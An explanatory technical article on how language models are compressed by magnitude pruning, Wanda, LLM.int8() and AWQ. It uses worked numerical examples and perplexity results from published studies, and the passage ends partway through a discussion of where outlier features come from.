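# Magnitude pruning, Wanda, LLM.int8() and AWQ: how they compress language models and how their effects on behaviour are compared

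## What is compressed in a language model, and what do pruning and quantization change?

Model compression reduces the memory or computation a trained neural network needs, while changing its output as little as possible. Large language models are usually compressed by pruning, which sets some of the model's numbers to zero, or by quantization, which keeps all the numbers but stores each in fewer bits. Magnitude pruning, the simplest pruning method, removes the numbers closest to zero and predates today's language models. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed Wanda, a replacement designed for language models, in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. For quantization, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) showed in *LLM.int8()* how to run very large models mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, and Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) reduced storage to 4 or even 3 bits per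 number in *AWQ*.

The main reason to compress a language model is to reduce the memory it needs. Lin and colleagues point out that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs 350 GB at the usual 16 bits per number, while a single NVIDIA B200 data-centre processor has 192 GB. But a compressed model no longer computes exactly what the original did. Measurements are needed to tell whether the difference affects anything users care about, such as the model's arithmetic or its refusal of harmful requests.

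### Linear layers, weights and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with the same design. The model represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, which each block transforms in turn. Inside a block, a self-attention part mixes information between tokens and a feed-forward part works on each token separately. Both parts do most of their computing in linear layers. Mozaffari's doctoral thesis, *Compression Trinity* (University of Toronto, 2026), lists four of these layers in self-attention (query, key, value and output) and three in the feed-forward part (up, gate and down).

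A linear layer multiplies a list of input numbers x by a table of numbers W, the weight matrix. The matrix has one row for each output and one column for each input, and output number i is

y_i = Σ_j W_ij · x_j

The entries of W are the weights. Training sets them, and they don't change with the text the model processes. The entries of x and y are activations, which the model computes anew for every token. An input channel is one input x_j together with the column of weights that multiplies it. Anyone with the model's files can read its weights, but seeing activations requires running text through the model, which is why some compression methods need sample text and others do not.

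Compression concentrates on linear layers because they hold most of the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 blocks, a width of 4,096 numbers per token and a feed-forward width of 14,336, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In each block, the query and output matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, the key and value matrices are each a quarter of that size, and the three feed-forward matrices have 4,096 × 14,336 entries each. Together, these matrices hold 218 million weights per block and 6.98 billion across all 32 blocks.

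Almost all the other parameters are in two large tables. One turns input tokens into lists of numbers, and the other turns the final list into token probabilities. The model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and separate input and output tables, according to the configuration reproduced in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), so the two tables add 1.05 billion parameters. The linear layers inside the blocks hold 87 percent of the model's 8.03 billion parameters.

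Older papers give higher shares. Dettmers and colleagues report 95 percent for models of 6.7 billion parameters and up, and Sun and colleagues report around 99 percent for the LLaMA models they pruned. Small models with large vocabularies have lower shares. The model card for Qwen3-8B-Base, part of Alibaba's Qwen family, lists 6.95 billion of 8.2 billion parameters outside the token tables, or 85 percent. The tables make up a smaller share of larger models. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 97 percent of parameters are outside them.

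### The memory sum

A number stored in 16 bits takes two bytes, so 8.03 billion parameters take 16.1 GB. They take 8.0 GB at 8 bits and 4.0 GB at 4 bits. Actual file sizes match this calculation. For example, Qwen's 16-bit release of Qwen3-8B, which has 8.2 billion parameters, takes up 16.4 GB.

Compressed models tend to be somewhat larger than a simple calculation gives, because compression usually skips the token tables. For example, NVIDIA's 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B quantizes only the linear layers inside the blocks, according to the model card for *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*. If the same is true of Llama 3.1 8B, its two tables still take up 2.1 GB whatever the precision of the other weights.

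| Bits per weight | All parameters at this precision | Only the blocks' linear layers at this precision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16.1 GB | 16.1 GB |
| 8 | 8.0 GB | 9.1 GB |
| 4 | 4.0 GB | 5.6 GB |

Running a model takes more memory than storing it, because the activations also take up memory. The University of Virginia guide *Selecting a GPU for Inference* adds 20 percent as a rule of thumb and warns that this can be too little.

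### Pruning: setting weights to zero

Pruning sets a weight to zero. The weight then contributes nothing to the output, so in principle the computer does not need to store it or multiply by it. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. How much memory or time this saves depends on where the zeros are.

Unstructured sparsity allows zeros anywhere in the matrix, which gives the pruning method the most freedom to keep the weights that matter but gains little speed on most hardware. GPUs, the processors that run most language models, are fast because they handle numbers in large regular blocks, and scattered zeros break that regularity. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) reports that unstructured pruning gives a negligible speedup and sometimes a slowdown, even with 95 percent of the weights removed. It may also save little storage.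 A common format records a column number beside each remaining weight, so if each takes 16 bits, a matrix with half its weights removed needs as much space as the full one.

Mishra and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed 2:4 sparsity as a compromise. In every group of four consecutive weights in a row, at most two may be nonzero. The file stores two values per group, each with a 2-bit code for its position. This reduces the storage for four 16-bit weights from 64 bits to 2 × 16 + 2 × 2 = 36 bits, a saving of 44 percent. NVIDIA GPUs since the Ampere generation of 2020 have circuits that read this format and skip the multiplications by zero. On the A100, the first of these GPUs, peak 16-bit throughput doubles from 312 to 624 trillion operations per second, but in practice only large matrix multiplications come near this speedup.

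2:4 sparsity restricts which weights can be removed. It removes two weights from each group of four neighbours in a row, even if one group contains four important weights and the next contains four useless ones. Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with a random matrix. Pruning it directly to the 2:4 pattern kept weights with a total magnitude of 83.7. Rearranging the columns first, to spread the large weights more evenly, raised the total to 102.9.

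Pruning half the weights in a 2:4 pattern saves less space than storing all of them at 8 bits. In Llama 3.1 8B, applying 2:4 sparsity to the blocks' linear layers reduces the model to 9.9 GB, while keeping every weight in those layers at 8 bits reduces it to 9.1 GB. The two methods can be combined by storing the weights that remain after pruning as integers.

### Quantization: storing numbers in fewer bits

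A 16-bit floating-point number can take tens of thousands of values. A 4-bit integer can take 16. Quantization maps the first onto the second by means of a step size, written Δ. It divides each weight by Δ, rounds to the nearest integer and stores the integer. To use the weight again, the computer multiplies the integer by Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w / Δ)

The usual Δ maps the weight with the largest absolute value to the end of the integer range. For N bits, Lin and colleagues write this as Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1). At 8 bits, Dettmers and colleagues divide by 127, which is 2^(N−1) − 1, so that the largest positive weight still fits into a signed integer. The corresponding divisor at 4 bits is 7.

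For example, four weights might be 0.7, −0.32, 0.18 and 0.04. The largest is 0.7, so at 4 bits the step Δ is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1, and the stored integers are 7, −3, 2 and 0. Multiplying these by Δ gives 0.7, −0.3, 0.2 and 0. No weight has changed by more than half a step, but the smallest is now zero. This procedure on its own is called round-to-nearest, and researchers use it as the baseline for judging more sophisticated methods.

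Round-to-nearest sets the step size Δ from the largest weight, so one large weight makes the grid coarser for all the others. Adding a weight of 2.1 to the same four raises Δ to 0.3, which rounds 0.7 to 0.6 and 0.18 to 0.3. Quantization methods therefore cut each row into groups and give every group its own step size. The number of weights in a group, called the group size, is commonly 128. Smaller groups give finer steps but require storing more step sizes. With a group size of 128 and a 16-bit step size, the overhead is 16 / 128 = 0.125 bits per weight, or roughly 0.1 GB in Llama 3.1 8B.

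A quantization method may round activations as well as weights. In labels such as W4A16, the number after W gives the bits per weight and the number after A gives the bits per activation. With W4A16, the GPU reads the 4-bit integers from memory, converts them back into 16-bit numbers and then multiplies as usual. This removes no arithmetic, but the model often runs faster because generating text one token at a time requires reading the weights from memory again for each token. Lin and colleagues found that reading the weights, not multiplication, limits generation speed for Llama-2-7B on a desktop GPU.

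In W8A8, both weights and activations are 8-bit integers, and the GPU multiplies the integers directly. This speeds up the arithmetic. The A100's peak rate for 8-bit integers, for example, is twice its rate for 16-bit numbers. The speedup helps most when arithmetic is the bottleneck, such as when a model reads a long prompt. Activations are harder to round than weights because a few of them can be far larger than the rest. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods, treats W4A16 and W8A8 as the standard settings. AWQ typically runs as W4A16. LLM.int8() is close to W8A8, but it handles the unusually large activations, and the weights that multiply them, in 16 bits.

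### Compression with and without further training

All four methods compress a model that has already been trained, without training it further. For quantization, this is called post-training quantization. Quantization-aware training instead rounds the weights during training, so that the remaining training steps can adjust to the rounding errors. Lin and colleagues set it aside for large language models because it takes too much compute. Pruning has also involved further training. Mishra and colleagues' original recipe for 2:4 sparsity was to train a network, prune it, and then repeat the entire training run with the zeros held in place. Few people have the compute to do this for a model with billions of parameters.

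Some methods calculate adjustments to the surviving weights. SparseGPT prunes weights and then changes the remaining ones to compensate, and GPTQ makes a similar adjustment after rounding. Magnitude pruning and Wanda leave the surviving weights unchanged.

Distillation instead trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or internal activations of the original, the teacher. It can be combined with pruning. NVIDIA made the Minitron models that von Rad and colleagues tested by cutting Llama 3.1 8B to about half its size, either removing whole layers or narrowing them, and then training what remained with the original model as its teacher.

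### Perplexity

The commonest test of a compressed model is how well it still predicts text. Researchers take a passage that the model did not see in training, often from Wikipedia, and look up the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number. In the definition given by Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, for a passage of t predicted tokens,

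PPL = exp( −(1/t) · Σ_i log p(x_i | x_<i) )

where p(x_i | x_<i) is the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If compression lowers the third probability to 0.001 and leaves the other two unchanged, the perplexity rises to 20. A few badly predicted tokens can therefore raise perplexity a great deal, but a change that affects only rare kinds of text can go unnoticed in an average over thousands of tokens.

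### Calibration text and the four methods

A calibration set is a small sample of text run through the original model before compression to measure the model's activations. The sample needs no questions or correct answers, because the method only records the typical size of the activations in each input channel. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. The choice of text can affect the result, since different text produces different activations.

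Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), who compared the safety of compressed models in *Beyond Perplexity*, sort the methods by this requirement:

| Method | Removes or rounds? | Needs calibration text? |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | Removes weights | No |
| Wanda | Removes weights | Yes |
| LLM.int8() | Rounds weights and activations | No |
| AWQ | Rounds weights | Yes |

LLM.int8() rounds activations but needs no sample of them in advance, because it calculates their step sizes from the user's text while the model is running. Wanda and AWQ must make their decisions about the weights beforehand, so they use a sample of activations to estimate which weights matter.

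### A small example layer

A layer with four inputs and two outputs is enough to follow each method by hand. Its weight matrix has the rows

[0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.6]
[−0.3, 0.2, 0.8, 0.05]

and its input is [1, 20, 1, 0.5]. The exact outputs are

y_1 = 0.9·1 − 0.1·20 + 0.4·1 + 0.6·0.5 = −0.4
y_2 = −0.3·1 + 0.2·20 + 0.8·1 + 0.05·0.5 = 4.525

Each row has four weights, so each row is also one complete group for 2:4 sparsity.

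The second input, 20, represents an outlier feature, which is a position in the model's internal list of numbers where the activations are many times larger than elsewhere for most tokens. Dettmers and colleagues found such features up to 20 times larger than the others, and Sun and colleagues describe them as about 100 times larger. In the example, the outlier is multiplied by small weights. The weight −0.1 is the smallest in its row by magnitude, yet it contributes −2 to the first output, more than any other weight in that row.

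## How does magnitude pruning work, and why does it damage large language models?

Magnitude pruning rests on the assumption that weights close to zero contribute little to the output. The procedure needs only the model's weights and a target sparsity:

1. Take the absolute value of every weight.
2. Find the threshold below which the target share of these values falls.
3. Set every weight below the threshold to zero and leave the others unchanged.

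Magnitude pruning can use one threshold for the whole network, which removes more weights from layers whose weights are small overall. The version that Sun and colleagues tested on language models sets a separate threshold for each layer, so every layer loses the same fraction of its weights. For 2:4 sparsity, the method zeroes the two weights that are smallest in magnitude in every group of four.

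At 50 percent sparsity, with one threshold for the layer, the example layer loses 0.05, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. Its rows become

[0.9, 0, 0.4, 0.6]
[0, 0, 0.8, 0]

and its outputs become 1.6 and 0.8, where the original layer gave −0.4 and 4.525. The four missing weights held only 19 percent of the layer's total magnitude. Nearly all the damage comes from the two weights on the outlier, −0.1 and 0.2, whose loss shifts the outputs by 2 and −4. If all four inputs were 1, the same pruning would move the outputs only from 1.8 to 1.9 and from 0.75 to 0.8.

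### Pruning small networks

Researchers doubted early on that magnitude was the right measure. In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, called deleting small weights a reasonable first strategy, "other things being equal", and proposed a better one. They defined a weight's saliency as the increase in training error that deleting it would cause. Deleting each weight in turn to measure this would take far too long, so they estimated it from the curvature of the error:

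s_k = h_kk · u_k² / 2

Here u_k is the weight and h_kk is the second derivative of the training error with respect to it. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the first derivatives are zero, and it ignores interactions between weights. If h_kk were the same for every weight, saliency and magnitude would rank the weights in the same order. But a weight of 0.1 with a second derivative of 50 has a saliency of 0.25, twice that of a weight of 0.5 with a second derivative of 1.

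Le Cun and colleagues compared ways of deleting weights from a network of about 2,600 parameters that read handwritten digits. Deleting weights by saliency raised the error much less than deleting them by magnitude. Random deletion raised it so much that the curve did not fit on the same graph. After pruning and retraining, the network performed almost as well as before with 60 percent of its parameters gone. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced a successor method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, states that magnitude pruning often eliminates the wrong weights, because small weights can be necessary for low error.

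Magnitude pruning became popular anyway, because retraining made up for many of its mistakes. Han, Pool and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, trained a network, removed the weights below a threshold in each layer, and trained the remaining ones further. The threshold was a multiple of the standard deviation of the layer's weights, set lower for sensitive layers. This method reduced AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. The first layer kept 84 percent of its weights, while the two largest layers kept 9 percent.

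Retraining works because the remaining weights can compensate for the removed ones. In one AlexNet layer, almost all the weights lay between −0.015 and 0.015 before pruning, and the remaining weights spread to between −0.025 and 0.025 after pruning and retraining. Han and colleagues found that retraining worked better when the pruned layers started from their trained values than when they were reinitialized. Pruning in several rounds, with retraining after each, raised the reduction in the number of weights from fivefold to ninefold.

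Han and colleagues could remove half of AlexNet's connections without retraining and without losing accuracy. *Train Flat, Then Compress* (2022) reports that BERT, an early language model with roughly 110 million parameters, kept its accuracy on four language tasks up to about 30 percent sparsity, also without retraining. These results gave reason to hope that much larger models, which have many more weights, would tolerate at least as much pruning.

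### What happened with large language models

Retraining large language models after pruning took too much computation. Even for AlexNet, Han and colleagues needed 173 hours to retrain, compared with 75 hours for the original training. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) therefore tested magnitude pruning without retraining on two of the largest open models of the time. Meta's OPT-175B could lose only about 10 percent of its weights before its accuracy fell significantly, while BLOOM-176B, from an international research collaboration, could lose about 30 percent.

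Magnitude pruning to 50 percent sparsity raised OPT-175B's perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 8.35 to about 43,000. The model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 75.6 percent to 0.02 percent. Perplexity also rose sharply in every smaller OPT model that Frantar and Alistarh pruned to 50 percent, but the damage did not increase steadily with size. Perplexity reached 17,000 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 168 for the 30-billion-parameter model.

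The first LLaMA models, which Meta released in 2023, suffered less. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights in their linear layers and measured perplexity on WikiText and mean accuracy on seven tasks, again without retraining:

| LLaMA model | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, pruned | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 59.99% | 46.94% |
| 13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 62.59% | 47.61% |
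| 30B | 4.77 | 7.54 | 65.38% | 53.83% |
| 65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 66.97% | 62.74% |

The pruned 65B model seems to have performed fairly well, losing about four percentage points of accuracy. But it still had more than 30 billion nonzero weights, predicted text slightly worse than the original 7B model, and was about as accurate as the original 13B model. Anyone who wanted a smaller model would have been better off using one of the original smaller ones.

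### Why small weights matter

The example layer suggests the reason, and a short calculation makes it general. Suppose that pruning removes a set R of weights from row i. Over many tokens, the average squared change in that row's output is

E[(Δy_i)²] = Σ_{j∈R} Σ_{k∈R} W_ij · W_ik · E[x_j · x_k]

where E stands for the average. If the inputs are uncorrelated and all have the same average square, this reduces to a constant times the sum of the squared weights in R. Removing the smallest weights is then the best possible choice. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) states the condition in matrix terms: magnitude pruning minimises the total squared change in the weights, which equals the change in the output only if the inputs' covariance matrix is the identity.

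Outlier features badly violate this condition. An input 20 times larger than the others has an average square 400 times larger, so a weight of 0.1 on that input matters as much as a weight of 2 elsewhere.

An experiment by Sun and colleagues supports this explanation. They ranked weights by magnitude only against others in the same input channel, and removed half of each channel. All the weights in a channel multiply the same activation, so the smallest weight in a channel makes the smallest contribution. Pruning this way reduced the perplexity of the pruned LLaMA-7B from 17.29 to 8.86 without using any information about activations. Comparing weights within each row gave 13.41. In the example layer, pruning by channel removes −0.3, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.05. The first output is still wrong, at 1.2, but the second is 4.8, close to the original 4.525, because the layer keeps the weight of 0.2 on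 the outlier.

Outliers are probably not the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues, citing Dettmers and colleagues, say that outliers emerge at around 6 billion parameters, but magnitude pruning to 50 percent also raised the perplexity of the 125-million-parameter OPT model from 27.66 to 193. *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* (2023) found that performance on one language task dropped sharply beyond about 40 percent sparsity for OPT-1.3B and about 60 percent for the much smaller BERT.

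*Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025) proposes a different cause, based on image networks. After pruning, activations vary less with each successive layer, until different inputs produce nearly the same output. Restoring this variation, without changing any trained weights, let magnitude-pruned networks outperform networks pruned by more elaborate criteria. The paper concludes that it matters very little which weights are removed. This does not seem to hold for language models, since removing a different set of weights from LLaMA-7B at the same sparsity nearly halved the perplexity.

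### Adjusting the weights that remain

Instead of retraining the whole model, one can adjust the surviving weights one layer at a time to keep each layer's outputs on sample text close to the original ones, which takes less compute. Sun and colleagues did this for LLaMA-7B after magnitude pruning, using the update step from SparseGPT. At 50 percent sparsity, perplexity fell to 12.56, still more than twice the original model's 5.68. With the 2:4 pattern, it fell from 42.13 to 21.36.

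These results came from choosing all the weights to remove in a layer before adjusting the rest. When Sun and colleagues alternated between removing and adjusting weights, as SparseGPT does, perplexity at 50 percent sparsity rose to 26.77, worse than with no adjustment.

Frantar and Alistarh saw a larger gain from AdaPrune, an earlier method that also selects weights by magnitude and then adjusts the others. With half the weights of OPT-1.3B removed, it reduced the model's perplexity from about 17,000 to 32.5. The original model scored 14.6, so the repaired model was still poor, though usable compared with the unrepaired one. The repair took over four hours for a fairly small model.

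More extensive retraining can give better results. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) argues that the limits on sparsity in language models result from the field's reliance on pruning in one step and are not intrinsic. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), pruning LLaMA-2-7B in stages and training it along the way gave a perplexity of 21 at 90 percent sparsity, compared with more than 6,000 for Wanda in one step. These results suggest that magnitude pruning fails on large models partly because the retraining is missing, and not only because of the models' size. They don't show that Han and colleagues' original method would work at this scale, because the newer methods are far more elaborate.

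### Newer models and lower sparsities

Magnitude pruning remains the standard baseline for new pruning methods. It needs no calibration text and almost no computation, so researchers can apply it to a model of any size. Comparing another method with it also shows how much that method gains from using information beyond the size of the weights.

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, used it this way on models with up to 405 billion parameters. The table gives their WikiText perplexities for magnitude pruning without any adjustment:

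| Model | Original | 50% sparsity | 2:4 sparsity | 65% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.12 | 14.89 | 54.39 | 37,000 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.12 | 4.99 | 6.33 | 13.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.84 | 150.9 | 765.3 | 34,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.64 | 17.91 | 1,100 | 8,300 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.34 | 40.27 | 10.55 | 11,000 |

At both 50% and 2:4 sparsity, the Llama 3.1 models perform much worse than Llama 2 models of similar size. The 405B model also does better under the 2:4 rule than when zeros can fall anywhere, although the 2:4 rule is stricter and usually does more damage. This may be because 2:4 sparsity removes exactly half the weights from every row, while a threshold for the whole layer can remove nearly all the weights from some rows, as it did with the second row of the example layer.

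Other recent models vary just as widely. Kong and colleagues found that with 2:4 sparsity, the perplexity of Qwen3 8B rose from 6.51 to 754, and its average score on six benchmarks fell from 68.3 to 31.9, roughly the level of guessing. Mistral 7B's perplexity rose only from 4.95 to 13.49, and its benchmark average of 42.1 was slightly higher than its 41.5 under Wanda. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B kept 35.5 percent of its original score at 60 percent sparsity.

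In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) also tested lower sparsities, pruning three models by 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent. On a test of social stereotypes, magnitude-pruned models answered much like the originals at moderate sparsity, but their answers then changed abruptly, mostly between 50 and 70 percent. At 50 percent, perplexity on a set of chat and instruction data rose from 4.37 to 6.29 for Mistral-7B, from 8.94 to 54.05 for Gemma-2-9B and from 4.44 to 37.45 for Phi-3.5-mini. Magnitude is therefore a poor guide to which weights matter, but it is far better than random selection, which gave perplexities from about 98,000 to 48 million when the same number of weights was removed.

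*Effective Model Pruning* (2025) argues for removing fewer weights. Across seven language models, magnitude pruning to a fixed 50 percent raised perplexity by about 3 points on average and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percent. Setting each model's sparsity from its own weights instead removed about 37 percent of them on average and kept the models within roughly 1 point of perplexity and 1 percent of accuracy of the originals. The paper attributes the damage more to the fixed target than to the use of magnitude. Kong and colleagues' results suggest that both matter, since at the same 50 percent target Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 150.9 after magnitude pruning and 8.76 after Wanda.

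Sparsities of 10 to 40 percent bring little practical benefit, however. Rath and Maliakkal found that their pruned models ran no faster on Apple hardware and took up exactly as much disk space as the originals, because ordinary file formats store a zero like any other number. The 2:4 pattern can save space and time, but it removes half the weights, and at that level magnitude pruning has already ruined several of the newer models.

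## How does LLM.int8() run a model in 8 bits without losing accuracy?

LLM.int8() does most of a model's matrix multiplication with 8-bit integers, but uses 16 bits for the few input channels that contain outlier features. If these were also quantized to 8 bits, one very large activation would force a coarse step size on all the others. This differs from the problem outlier features cause in magnitude pruning, where they lead the method to remove the wrong weights.

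### Absmax quantization

The most common 8-bit method is absmax quantization, short for "absolute maximum". It is round-to-nearest, applied to activations as well as weights, with a step size that turns the largest absolute value in a matrix into 127:

Δ = max|x| / 127

The example layer's input is [1, 20, 1, 0.5], so Δ is 20 / 127 = 0.157. The stored integers are 6, 127, 6 and 3, which stand for 0.945, 20, 0.945 and 0.472. The outlier is stored exactly, but the three ordinary inputs are each about 5.5 percent too small, and any input below 0.079 would become zero.

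An 8-bit integer has 255 levels, from −127 to 127, but the ordinary inputs in this example reach only the sixth level from zero. Real outliers can leave ordinary values even fewer levels. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) calculate in *SmoothQuant* that when an outlier is 100 times larger than the other activations, the others have only two or three usable levels.

A variant called zeropoint quantization spreads the levels between the smallest and largest values instead of centring them on zero. For the example input, this halves the step to 0.077. It helps real models because almost every outlier feature is either always positive or always negative. But it needs extra arithmetic on GPUs because they lack a special instruction for it.

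### Outlier features

Dettmers and colleagues looked for outlier features in ten models with 117 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a hidden dimension as an outlier feature if it had values of magnitude 6 or more in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6 percent of the tokens. The models came from three different software frameworks, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the outliers.

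In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a passage of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values across all layers, but they all fell in six hidden dimensions. The 13-billion-parameter model had seven. Values in ordinary dimensions usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5, while the most common outlier in the 13-billion-parameter model had a median of −58.

The model depends heavily on these few dimensions. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1 percent. Zeroing the outlier dimensions also disrupted self-attention, in which each token distributes its attention over other tokens. The largest share given to any one token fell from about 40 to about 20 percent on average. A quantization method therefore can't simply clip outliers to smaller values. Wanda and AWQ use the same large activations to decide which weights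 matter most.

### Separate step sizes for tokens and outputs

An obvious improvement is to use more than one step size. Dettmers and colleagues give each token's activations one step size, Δx, and each output's weights another, Δw_i. They call this vector-wise quantization. With x̂ and Ŵ for the stored integers, output i for one token is

y_i ≈ Δx · Δw_i · Σ_j Ŵ_ij · x̂_j

Both step sizes stand outside the sum, so the GPU can add up all the integer products first and rescale the total once.

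Vector-wise quantization works well for weights but does little for activations, because outlier features occur in most tokens of a large model. Each token has its own step size, but an outlier in the token makes that step too coarse for the token's other values. In the example layer, the first output is −0.474 instead of the exact −0.4. The second output, 4.526, is almost exact only because two errors cancel.

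Giving each input channel its own step size would isolate the outliers. Xiao and colleagues simulated this for OPT-66B and measured an average accuracy of 69.4 percent on four tasks, compared with 69.5 percent for the original model and 32.9 percent with a step size per token. But a step size that differs between channels cannot be factored out of the sum over channels, so the GPU would have to rescale each product before adding it, which its fast integer circuits cannot do.

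### The LLM.int8() procedure

LLM.int8() keeps vector-wise quantization for most channels and takes the outliers out of it. It converts the weights to 8-bit integers when the model is loaded. Then, each time a linear layer receives activations, it does the following:

1. Find every input channel in which at least one token has an activation of magnitude greater than 6.0.
2. Multiply these channels by their weights in 16-bit arithmetic.
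3. In the remaining channels, calculate one step size for each token from its largest remaining activation, and round the activations to 8-bit integers.
4. Multiply these by the 8-bit weights, which have one step size per output, and add up the products as 32-bit integers.
5. Multiply each total by its two step sizes and add the 16-bit result from step 2.

Dettmers and colleagues write the weight matrix with a column, rather than a row, for each output, so they describe one scale per row of activations and one per column of weights. They chose the threshold of 6.0 because treating every feature that large or larger as an outlier was enough to stop the rise in perplexity. More than 99.9 percent of the values still go through 8-bit multiplication.

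In the example layer, only the second input exceeds 6. Its contributions, computed in 16 bits, are −0.1 · 20 = −2 and 0.2 · 20 = 4. The largest remaining input is 1, so Δx falls from 0.157 to 1 / 127 = 0.0079. The inputs 1, 1 and 0.5 become 127, 127 and 64, which stand for 1, 1 and 0.504.

The first output's remaining weights are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. Their step size is 0.9 / 127, and they become 127, 56 and 85. The integer sum is

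127 · 127 + 56 · 127 + 85 · 64 = 28,681

Multiplying by the two step sizes gives 1.6004, and adding −2 gives −0.3996. The error in the first output has fallen from 0.074 to 0.0004. The same steps give 4.523 for the second output, whose exact value is 4.525.

LLM.int8() needs no calibration set because it finds the outliers and the activations' step sizes while the model is running. It rounds the activations as well as the weights and multiplies integers by integers, so some later papers are wrong to describe it as a weight-only method. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026), a review of quantized models in use, correctly lists it under W8A8 (8-bit weights and 8-bit activations). LLM.int8() keeps one part of self-attention in 16 bits, where activations multiply other activations, because there are no weights there to compress.

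### Effect on accuracy

Dettmers and colleagues measured perplexity on C4 for five models that differed in size. The uncompressed models in this comparison used 32-bit numbers:

| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, one step size per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Absmax, vector-wise | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
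| Zeropoint, vector-wise | 25.72 | 15.94 | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With plain absmax quantization, the 13-billion-parameter model predicted text worse than the 1.3-billion-parameter model. With LLM.int8(), the larger model's perplexity was 12.45, the same as before quantization.

How much each of the two parts of LLM.int8() helps depends on the model's size. At 13 billion parameters, handling outliers separately accounts for nearly all the gain. Adding this step to a simpler scheme, with a separate step size for each token but not for each output of the weight matrix, gave a perplexity of 12.46. In the smallest model, the same combination gave 30.76, well above the full method's 25.83, so the separate step sizes for the weights made a large difference there.

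Xiao and colleagues, who were proposing a competing method, confirmed that LLM.int8() preserves accuracy on a much larger model, OPT-175B. The model averaged 66.9 percent on seven tasks in 16 bits, 66.7 percent with LLM.int8() and 35.5 percent with plain 8-bit rounding.

### Memory and speed

LLM.int8() reduced the memory needed for BLOOM-176B by a factor of 1.96. In 2022, this let a server with eight RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards, each with 24 GB of memory, run OPT-175B or BLOOM-176B. The largest OPT model that the same server could run in 16 bits had 66 billion parameters.

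The method is less successful at saving time, because searching for outliers, rounding activations, carrying out two multiplications and combining the results offset the gain from faster integer arithmetic. Dettmers and colleagues timed a single multiplication from the feed-forward part of GPT-3 models of various sizes. LLM.int8() ran 1.81 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic at the size used in the 175-billion-parameter model, but only 0.86 times as fast at the 6.7-billion size and 0.14 times as fast at the smallest.

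The speed gain on large layers mostly disappeared when running a whole model. On eight A100 GPUs, BLOOM-176B took 253 milliseconds per token with LLM.int8() and 239 in 16 bits. With LLM.int8() it could also run on three of these GPUs, at 247 milliseconds per token. Xiao and colleagues found a larger slowdown for OPT-13B, which took 237 milliseconds to read four passages of 256 tokens with LLM.int8() and 153 in 16 bits. For OPT-30B and passages of 512 tokens, LLM.int8() took about as long as 16 bits.

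### Do outliers come from size or from training?

In the models that Dettmers and colleagues studied, outlier features seemed to spread suddenly as the models got larger. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected rose from 65 to 100 percent, and the share of tokens from 35 to 75 percent. But the change looked gradual when they plotted it against perplexity instead of parameter count. They concluded that size was probably only one factor, along with others such as the amount and quality of training data.

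Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) argued in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* that outliers depend on how developers train a model and are not an inherent result of size. They trained the same 6-billion-parameter design several times, changing one or two settings at a time, and then rounded the weights and activations to 8 bits with the vector-wise method.

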